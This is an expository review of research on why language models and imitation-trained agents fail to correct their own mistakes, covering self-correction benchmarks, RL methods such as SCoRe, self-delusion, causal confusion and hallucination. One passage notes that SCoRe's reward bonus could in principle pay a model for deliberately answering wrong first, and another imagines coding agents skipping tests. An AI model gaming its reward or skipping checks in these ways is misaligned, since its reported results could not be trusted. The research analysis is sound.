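An error can also do damage without causing further errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated several kinds of failure in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model, usually Qwen3-8B with thinking off, received a record with a short code and two numbers. It had to number the record, copy the code and add the two numbers, or flag the record instead if the code had appeared before.

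Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half of the run to 11 per 1,000 in the second, while accuracy on the current record stayed roughly stable and the record counter had no errors in 8,000 steps. Part of the rise came from repeats of codes seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run. The rest came from false alarms, which increased from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second, totalled across all runs.

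The counter was reliable only while its last value was right. In a follow-up experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own past answers. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. Sinha and colleagues' measure would count each of those later steps as correct, since the model added 1 each time.

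When a reminder of the true count preceded each new message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. So the model could easily correct its count when given the right value from outside. Without the reminder, it could in principle have recounted the records in its context, but it continued the sequence instead. The reminders were always exact, and most agents don't get exact feedback at every step.

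### The same error under another name

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by presenting the same error once in the user's message and once at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued.

One of the questions was "What is 1 + 1?", and the statement after it gave the answer as 3. The model corrected this statement and explained why when it came from the user, but ended its turn when the same statement appeared as its own answer.

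Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (success rate after the model's own error) / (success rate after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 75%. Across 14 open models without thinking, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, two closed Anthropic models that have since been superseded.

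Tsui had inserted most of these errors, so they were not the models' own. In a further test, Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. That is a minimum for the share of errors a model could have corrected but didn't, and it is far lower than a reader might expect in ordinary use from the headline figure.

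The likely cause is the training data. In fine-tuning datasets, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "however" and "hmm". The typical example contained none of these words in five ordinary datasets, but 170 in one written by a thinking model.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. The tests were mathematical, but over 98% of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking rather than new knowledge.

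Tsui also found a consistent difference in two of the models' internal activity between errors in the user's message and errors in their own answer. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for the user's errors made the models correct their own errors more often. "Wait" caused almost no shift of this kind, so it must work in some other way.

These tests contain only wrong answers, so they can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. Kumar and colleagues' first experiment suggests that this is a real risk, because asking the model to look for an error turned more than three times as many answers from right to wrong as it corrected.

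### Does RL or thinking deserve the credit?

Thinking models have usually gone through RL, so either the thinking or the RL could explain why they handle errors better. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models may stop self-conditioning because RL trained them to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. They also suggest that the past may influence the models less because the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the conversation after each turn. In the reasoning the team inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers.

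Tsui provides a useful comparison. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own output.

| Model | Without thinking | Without thinking, "Wait" added | With thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its thinking version, R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and its thinking version | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |

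The Qwen3 models in the first two rows use the same weights with and without thinking. RL had already shaped those weights, but the models still left most of the errors uncorrected when thinking was off. Prior RL training is therefore not enough to make a model correct most of its errors. Most of the difference in correction comes from what the model writes before it answers.

But not all written reasoning helps. Self-conditioning persisted when Sinha and colleagues asked ordinary Gemma models to reason step by step. The comparison with thinking models is not quite fair, because the Gemma models had to keep their earlier reasoning, including its errors, in the context, while the thinking models did not.

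A model can also learn the habit of correcting itself without any RL of its own. DeepSeek made smaller thinking models purely by imitation, fine-tuning Llama models on 600,000 examples of reasoning. Their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the original Llama models. The examples came from a model trained with RL, and they recorded false starts in detail that people seldom write down. Most plausibly, RL made correction a habit in one model and imitation then passed it on to others.

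### Putting mistakes into the training text

If polished text is the problem, one remedy is to train on text that includes mistakes and their corrections. Ye and colleagues tried this by training models from scratch on computer-generated school mathematics problems. The typical mistake in these problems is to start calculating a quantity before the numbers it depends on are available.

Researchers first trained models on correct solutions only. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state could predict with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. In the rare cases where the model had chosen the wrong quantity, the classifier detected the error about 60% of the time. So a model trained only on correct work can still represent, fairly often, that it has just made a mistake.

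Using that signal to correct mistakes was harder. The team had the model retry a step whenever the classifier flagged it, but on one set of the hardest problems this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have helped considerably more, so part of the difficulty was still in detecting mistakes.

Next, the team put errors into the training solutions. A correct step might come after the start of a wrong one and a special marker cancelling it. With a 50% chance of such an error at each step, accuracy on problems of the same difficulty rose from 78% to 94%. The total amount of text was the same, so these models had seen fewer problems.

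Training on so many mistakes mostly did not lead the models to make more of them. When 20% of the steps in the training data contained errors, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. There are many ways to get a step wrong, and each one was less likely than a correct step, so a model that chose likely continuations still mostly chose correct ones.

Error correction was much harder to teach after the model had completed its pretraining on correct solutions. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights, did not work. Updating all the weights worked, but only with about as much new data as the original pretraining had used.

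Tsui, by contrast, got a large effect by fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on about 5,000 examples. The difference is probably due to what the models had learned before. Ye and colleagues' models had never seen a correction of any kind, whereas Llama had been pretrained on a broad range of human writing and could already correct other people's errors. Fine-tuning only had to make it apply that ability to its own errors.

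Good corrections are also hard to find outside artificial problems. Ye and colleagues therefore tried a crude substitute, inserting a later step from the same solution too early as a fake mistake. According to their slides for *Physics of Language Models*, this still raised accuracy from 78% to 91%.

These models learned to correct themselves by next-token prediction alone, without rewards or attempts of their own. This is strong evidence that imitation can teach at least some self-correction. The training worked in a setting where a program could generate unlimited mistakes of the kind the model would make, each with a correction guaranteed to be right.

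### Why copying repairs was not enough for Gemini

Kumar and colleagues studied a more realistic problem, in which the examples had to come from the model itself. They collected pairs of attempts by Gemini 1.5 Flash and tried two kinds of imitation. One used only pairs in which the second attempt corrected the first, and the other matched wrong answers with separately generated right ones. They also tried adding examples to each in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

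| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful repairs, plus unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, plus unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
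| SCoRe, the team's RL method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

All figures are shares of the full set of problems. The best imitation method gained 1.8 percentage points between the attempts. The method in the fifth row never changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons for this. The first is *distribution shift*. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model got better at repairing the stored first attempts and worse at repairing its own new ones.

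The result was similar on a programming test. The model trained on paired answers repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, and SCoRe repaired 60.6%. But when the models revised their own programs, the first model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

The other reason is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best answer at once and then barely edit it. Fresh data from the model's own attempts do not prevent this. When the team applied ordinary RL to the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gain from the first to the second did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by repairing its first answer or by getting it right and repeating it. The second strategy is apparently easier to learn, but it does not teach the model to repair its mistakes.

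SCoRe discourages the easy solution in two stages:

1. Only the second attempt earns a reward, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model, so the model can't simply improve them and has to learn to make better revisions.
2. Both attempts earn rewards. The second also gets a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is a positive constant, preferably above 1.

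With the bonus, the second attempt earns 1 + α for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, and −α for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. If α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right answers, so a model could in principle increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. There is no sign of this in the mathematics experiment, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

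The change in score from the first attempt to the second was 15.6 points better than the original model's. Only 1.2 of those points came from correcting more wrong answers, and the other 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. In programming, most of the gain came from successful repairs, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems.

Each part of the method contributed to the improvement between attempts. Without the first stage, the model gained 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it gained 2.6. Replacing RL with imitation of successful repairs in the second stage also reduced the gain to 2.2. RL on single attempts made the model better at mathematics but not at reviewing its own work. It produced the most accurate first answers, at 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when the model was asked to revise them.

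Thinking models get around this to some extent, because they make and correct their mistakes before giving the final answer, which determines the reward. If correcting a mistake in the reasoning leads to a right answer, even simple RL on final answers will reinforce the correction.

### A teacher who knows the answer

Methods such as DAgger take a middle way, in which a teacher corrects the learner's own attempts. Correcting a learner can be harder than doing the task. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) made correction easier by giving the teacher information that the learner doesn't have, such as the location of every object in ALFWorld.

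The learner, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first imitated demonstrations and succeeded in 65.7% of new games. It then played by itself, and the teacher, GPT-4o, rewrote the reasoning and actions in the learner's failed games. After several rounds, the learner succeeded in 91.8% of new games. GPT-4o succeeded in 65.7% when it played without the extra information it had as the teacher.

The teacher had to use its extra information sparingly. A correction such as "the mug is on shelf 3" is useless to a learner who can't know that, whereas "look first where people usually keep mugs" will help in other games too. Teachers that used very little of their extra information produced a success rate of 73.1%, and those that used too much produced 5.2%. The method needs outcomes only to find the failed games, and the rest is imitation. So, as with DAgger, much of the benefit seems to come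 from data on the learner's own mistakes.

### Recovery in agents that use tools

An agent's environment often indicates that something went wrong, a signal Gemini lacked in the mathematics experiment. Locating the error and changing course are harder.

The most direct recent test is in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, where Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared small Qwen3 models before and after RL on whole runs. They used two tasks in which they could score single actions: a programming task and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole.

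They placed both versions in the same situations, half taken from each version's runs. The version with RL chose the better action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations. RL had not improved its choice of individual actions and may have made it slightly worse.

The result was different when the team inserted a wrong action just beforehand:

| After an inserted error | Before RL | After RL |
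| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishes the programming task | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| Finishes FrozenLake | 38.6% | 51.3% |

In these situations the version with RL also chose the better next action about two thirds of the time. RL seems to have taught the agents to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them. This fits the idea that learning from outcomes matters most in situations the demonstrations don't cover. However, the comparison is with the model before RL, not with one trained on demonstrations of recovery.

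Recovering from mistakes takes extra turns, and RL with a generous turn limit gives an agent little reason to be careful. After RL, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.0% of the programming tasks in at least one of eight tries when given the full number of turns, up from 48.3%. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, down from 34.0%. Varying the turn limit during training raised the post-RL results to 61.2% and 38.1%. Zhu and colleagues warn that the usual training prepares agents poorly for jobs with irreversible steps, such as financial transactions.

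Models can be trained specifically to recover from their mistakes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues observe that ordinary RL reduces a failed run to a low score, which gives the model little information about how to improve. Their method adds a simulated diagnosis of the error to each failed run, then has the current model try several ways to continue. Ready-made collections of corrections go out of date as the model's mistakes change, which is the distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues found. The method modestly improved Qwen3-8B, raising its error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

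RL can also fail badly in this setting. In some of the experiments in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), performance suddenly collapsed because the models stopped producing tool calls in the right format, although their underlying ability was intact. Alternating RL with SFT made training much more stable, but the resulting models did worse on unfamiliar formats and content.

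All of these agents are far smaller than the leading models, which now generally think before they act. Thinking first should protect the leading models from the simplest forms of self-conditioning. But deleting an agent's old reasoning leaves the faulty file it wrote or the wrong conclusion in its notes, and Serval's counter shows how long such an error can persist when nothing contradicts it.

Software around the model often supplies the evidence that it has made a mistake. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Google's agent toolkit can retry a failed tool up to three times with guidance for reflecting on the error, and Anthropic's Claude Code lets developers add an explanation after a failed call. This helps only when a tool reports a failure. If the call succeeds but the agent asked for the wrong thing, the agent has to notice the mistake itself.

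## Mistaking one's own action for evidence

Most of the failures described so far begin with an imperfect copy of the demonstrator, so better copying would reduce them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that even a perfect predictor of the demonstrator would have. It can arise whenever the demonstrator knew something that the recordings leave out.

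The paper opens with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast food chatbot. The chatbot tells the customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again it goes back to cheeseburgers. The chatbot had no information about the menu when it first answered, but it later treated its own answer as if someone who had seen the menu had written it.

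### A prize, a frog and an informed expert

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and opens the right box every time. Recordings of the expert show which box was opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

A model trained on these recordings can predict the expert perfectly. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has chosen, it predicts the prize with probability 1 and is always right.

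When the model chooses instead of the expert, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, in the same proportions as the expert. Its choice then becomes part of the sequence it uses to predict what comes next. In every recording that starts with this choice, a prize follows, so the model predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is 1/2.

More recordings would not help, because all of them would show a prize. A larger network would not help either. The prediction is correct for the expert's choices, but the expert didn't make this choice. Ortega and colleagues call the error *self-delusion*.

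The same error can affect a coding agent that copies a programmer's habit of skipping tests. Suppose the programmer skips the final run 90% of the time when the tests have just passed and 10% of the time when they have not, and both cases are equally common. If the programmer's log shows a skipped run, there is a 90% chance that the code works. When the agent skips the run, the chance is still 50%, but a pure predictor will continue as if it were 90%.

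### Conditioning and intervening

To *condition* on an event is to update one's probabilities as one should after observing it. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, the location of the prize), a the action and o the observation that follows. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for each possible θ and scale the results to add up to 1. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The formula includes this factor when the expert chose the action, because an informed person's choice is evidence about what that person knows.

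An *intervention* sets the action independently of θ. In the notation of causal inference, the *do-operator* marks such an action as do(a), and the formula becomes

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is gone, because an agent that chooses without knowing θ is equally likely to make this choice whatever θ is. The factor for the observation remains, because what is in the box still depends on where the prize is. So an agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from having taken them.

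Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. With the intervention formula, it concludes that the prize is in box 2. With the conditioning formula, both locations get a weight of zero, which means the model had assigned zero probability to what it now observes. Box 2 gets zero because the expert would never have opened box 1 if the prize were in box 2, and box 1 gets zero because it would not contain a frog if it held the prize.

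Applying the do-operator requires knowing what causes what. If a host secretly put the prize into whichever box the player had picked, choosing a box would determine where the prize is, and a prediction of 1 would be correct. The recordings would look the same in both games, so they can't show which formula to use. But a single blind choice that revealed a frog would rule out the secret host.

The distinction doesn't matter if the agent can see θ, because it then has nothing more to learn about θ from its own actions. People may need something like the do-operator for their own movements. Ortega and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each movement command, and that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

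### When failure counts as confirmation

In a longer task, self-delusion can prevent an agent from learning from its failures. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers that pay out at different rates. In their version, one of five levers pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best but is a little careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

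The table shows how one pull changes the odds that the lever is the best one, compared with any other lever.

| Result of the pull | If the agent treats the pull as the expert's | If the agent treats the pull as its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lever pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| The lever does not pay | × 2 | × 1/3 |

The expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, so under conditioning each pull multiplies by 6 the odds that the lever is the best, before the result is known. A failure then divides those odds by 3, so each failed pull doubles them overall.

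Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, with 20 rounds per run. In one run with conditioning, the agent pulled the same wrong lever 19 times, although it paid only five times. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong lever, and in the third it settled on the right one. In all three runs with intervention, the agent tried several levers and ended on the right one.

The problem is smaller when results are more informative. If the best lever paid 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would divide the odds by 19. That outweighs the factor of 6, so even an agent that treated its own pulls as evidence would soon give up on a bad lever. Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion has little effect in domains where observations reveal most of what the expert knew. A coding agent usually learns much more from a failed test than a gambler learns from one unlucky pull, but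 it has to run the tests to get that correction.

Self-delusion does not explain every case in which a model repeats its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues measured self-conditioning in a running-total task where the model had the whole dictionary in its context, so there was no hidden fact for it to infer from its own actions.

### Teaching an agent to discount its own choices

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose uses one training signal for observations and another for actions. For observations, the agent learns to predict what the environment actually returned (*factual teaching*). For actions, it goes through these steps (*counterfactual teaching*):

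1. The agent estimates how likely the expert would be to take each possible action.
2. It draws an action at random from this estimate and carries it out.
3. The expert, who knows θ and has followed the run, states what it would have done.
4. Training makes the expert's answer more probable. The agent's own action stays in the history, but training does not penalise it.

In data collected this way, the agent's past actions provide no information about θ beyond what it had already observed, so the network learns not to treat them as extra evidence. The resulting policy is equivalent to *Thompson sampling*. At each step, the agent in effect draws a guess about θ from the evidence so far and acts as the expert would if that guess were true.

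The procedure closely resembles DAgger, but the reason for using it is different. DAgger would add little if the learner could copy its expert exactly, whereas counterfactual teaching is still needed no matter how large the network and dataset are.

The expert has to know the hidden fact and be available during training, because recordings of the expert aren't a substitute. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 2 and the agent opens box 1. The rest of the recording then shows the result of opening box 2, which the agent didn't do. Switching to a recording that starts with box 1 doesn't work either, because the prize was in a different place that day.

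Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone. Later work suggests that extra assumptions can sometimes make up for the missing expert. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline records in which ticket prices and sales both rise during the holidays. A learner could wrongly conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs affect prices but not the demand for tickets, so the learner can estimate the effect of price from how sales respond to price changes caused by fuel costs. In this example the records are misleading about other people's actions, but Shao adapts the method to imitation.

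*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that determines whether a learner can imitate an expert whose observations differ from its own and, if so, finds a suitable policy. These methods depend on assumptions about what causes what, which the recordings alone can't supply.

With language models, the same word may come from the user in one conversation and from the model in another. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network should treat a token it wrote itself as a different symbol from the same token written by someone else. For three tokens with two possible values each, this increases the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. Chat models receive markers that show whose turn it is, so they have the information to tell the two apart. But ordinary pretraining gives them no reason to use it in this way, because other writers produced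 nearly all of the text.

### When practice reveals what was hidden

Counterfactual teaching may be more than an agent needs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks in which the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run. They identify two main conditions under which training on the learner's own runs is enough:

- The history of the run eventually reveals the hidden fact.
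- The expert could recover from the learner's early mistakes at limited cost.

In these tasks, the average performance of a learner trained on its own runs approaches the expert's as the run gets longer, if the learner can eventually match the expert's choices. For a learner trained only on recordings, the performance guarantee depends on the sum of all its errors, including those it made before it had seen enough to choose correctly. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some tasks such a learner never catches up with the expert.

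The guarantee for on-policy training covers both DAgger and methods that never query the expert. Those methods run the learner in the environment and adjust it until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. So the agent has to act during training, but it doesn't always need an informed expert to query.

Swamy and colleagues tested the two update formulas on the lever problem over 2,000 rounds, varying how careless the expert was and how often the feedback was wrong. With the intervention formula, the agent did as well as the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. With the conditioning formula, a slight change in either setting could turn success into failure. In the failures, the agent picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, which researchers call *latching*, so it was right in one run out of five.

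A more careless expert made latching less common because each pull was weaker evidence of which lever was best. If the expert pulled the best lever 24% of the time and each of the others 19%, seeing a lever pulled would multiply the odds that that lever was best by only about 1.3, and a failure would easily outweigh that.

The team also trained neural networks to control a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The expert saw the target speed, while the learner saw only whether the robot was running above or below that speed. A memory of the last five steps should have helped the learner work out the target, but with ordinary imitation it made the learner worse. With DAgger, the memory caused no sharp drop in performance, and the learner eventually predicted the expert's actions better than it did without the memory.

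In another task, the target speed became visible to the learners at step 200. Every learner's error fell at that point, and the DAgger learners' errors fell particularly far.

### The same symptom with nothing hidden

A learner can also wrongly rely on its past actions even when it has all the information it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so an imitator may learn to brake only when the light is on. If someone covers the dashboard, the imitator has to use the view through the windscreen and drives well.

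The imitator treats an effect of the expert's action as the cause of that action, an error called *causal misidentification* or *causal confusion*. Unlike the location of the prize, the true cause (the pedestrian) is visible to the imitator through the windscreen.

The mistake doesn't show up on held-out demonstrations, because the light predicts braking there too. In a driving simulation that de Haan and colleagues cite, giving the imitator its recent positions improved its predictions on held-out demonstrations. But when it drove, it needed more than twice as many human interventions as the version without them (2.94 against 1.30) and covered about half the distance.

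De Haan and colleagues look for the true causes by training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then testing which subset works. They can ask the expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. If no expert is available, they let the network act on different subsets and compare the rewards, which provide information that the demonstrations lacked.

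Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. They argue that there is no hidden cause, since the learner has access to every relevant variable, and that the learner would copy the expert correctly given enough varied data and a flexible enough network. They attribute the failure to *covariate shift*, the mismatch between training and use that DAgger was designed to reduce. Feedback makes the shift worse because when the learner brakes a car by mistake, its next input includes that braking, and it brakes again.

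They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Do the demonstrations cover the learner's situations? | What is enough for good performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Many demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, though some may be rare | The existing demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers questions during training |

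In the Goldilocks regime, the simulator shows which situations the learner gets into, and training can then correct for how they differ from the expert's. This keeps the total error roughly proportional to the length of the task without asking the expert anything more. Spencer and colleagues also found that popular benchmarks for imitation learning were in the easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well. Results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about the harder cases.

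Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would harm an imitator even with unlimited data, which narrows the disagreement. Where nothing is hidden, data that better covers the situations the learner encounters can solve the problem without the agent having to reason about interventions.

Causal confusion has been hard to prevent in practice. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses recordings alone to try to prevent one common form, in which the imitator repeats its previous action. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes the wider problem as an ongoing risk. For instance, some recent robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each form has so far needed its own fix, unless one is willing to ask an expert repeatedly, as in DAgger.

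### Expecting to play badly later

The hidden fact can also be how competent the demonstrator is. People often use a predictor as an agent by asking it for the actions that would lead to success. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the agent too cautious.

In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2 whatever they choose next. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

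Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them open with a diamond, but only a quarter of those go on to play two more, so 1/8 of all players win this way. Another 1/4 win after opening with a heart. Among the winners, only one in three opened with a diamond:

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

When asked for a winning player's moves, this model opens with the best card, a diamond, only a third of the time, because random players who open with a diamond usually don't play two more. Yet once the model has played a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*.

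A coding agent might avoid rewriting a badly designed module for the same reason. If most programmers in its training data abandoned such rewrites halfway, the agent may predict that any rewrite it starts will fail, even if it could finish.

The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, and retrain it on them. The table shows the results of applying this rule exactly.

| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
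| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players | 1/2 | 37.5% |
| Model asked for a winner's moves | 1/3 | 66.7% |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 75.0% |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 83.3% |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 90.0% |

Each round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, because that opening now always wins, while a heart wins half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy in any task of finite length with finitely many situations and actions, provided that the original policy gives every action some chance. If nobody in the data had ever played a diamond, the model could not learn to play one this way.

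Some developers of coding agents use filtered imitation, which means retraining on successes. It requires no expert, but something has to determine which games were wins.

Douglas and colleagues tested both problems on small *Decision Transformers*, networks that receive a desired result and predict the actions that go with it. To test self-delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The model learned from the games of experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to predict that the lock opens once a player has flipped the relevant switches, and it predicted the same for its own guesses.

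The team then fine-tuned the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Being certain of an event with a true probability of one in four would give 1.39. But the model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, while a model trained only on random moves reached 0.05%. Nearly all of the skill came from imitation, and the feedback mainly corrected the model's expectations about its own actions.

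In noughts and crosses, the model learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played for a win against a random opponent. Two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. Its measured incoherence when going first fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory guarantees a decline only after many rounds, so this result doesn't contradict the theory, but it gives little reason to attribute the better play to greater coherence.

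Douglas and colleagues suggest that RL and similar methods reduce both problems in language models by training them on their own outputs. Their experiments do not test this at full scale.

### Learning to answer from people who knew more

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with apparent confidence, which researchers call *hallucination*. One possible cause is imitating better-informed people, as Leo Gao argued in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A knowledgeable person seldom needs to ask a question before answering. A model that imitates this person asks just as seldom, although it has less information. To continue as the person would, it has to guess the missing information and then write as if that information had been available from the start.

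Gao's argument also implies that a model that knows more than its demonstrators would learn to look up things it already knows. A difference in skill can cause the same kind of problem, even if the demonstrator has no secret information. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit without the skill will get its sums wrong.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about fine-tuning in 2023. If the examples contain facts the model doesn't know, training rewards it for giving answers it has no basis for, and it may learn to do so in general.

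Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this conjecture on PaLM 2, a Google model. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped early, before it had learned many of the unknown facts, they did almost no harm. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to their number. The most extreme case used only unknown facts for fine-tuning. On questions it had originally always answered correctly, the model scored 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after it had learned all the new facts.

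The team also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table gives the results, as shares of all test questions, when half of the examples were unknown.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers, fully learned | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
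| "I don't know" for unknown facts, fully learned | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels removed well over half of the wrong answers, at the cost of some right ones.

These results fit Schulman's argument but do not prove it. His argument predicts that the model will guess about things it doesn't know, but much of the damage was to things it had known. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned a general habit of answering without a basis in its knowledge. Consistent with that, the harm extended to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence for another explanation, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

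Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) test this more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. For the questions it knew least about, they used only examples whose labelled answer was B or C. On other unfamiliar questions, the model's answers then moved towards an even split between B and C.

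They then labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know". The model gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model's replies no longer depended on familiarity. So imitation can teach a model to admit ignorance if the examples match what the *model* doesn't know. Human demonstrators who write down only what they themselves know can't supply such examples without information about the model.

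Hallucination would occur even without better-informed demonstrators. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining can produce false statements even from text with no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This analysis does not depend on the model mistaking its own words for evidence.

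Self-delusion may still explain why a model sticks to a false statement after making it. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The guess then becomes part of the model's context. People who write down an author's name have usually checked it, so the model, trained on human writing, continues as if Maxwell were the author.

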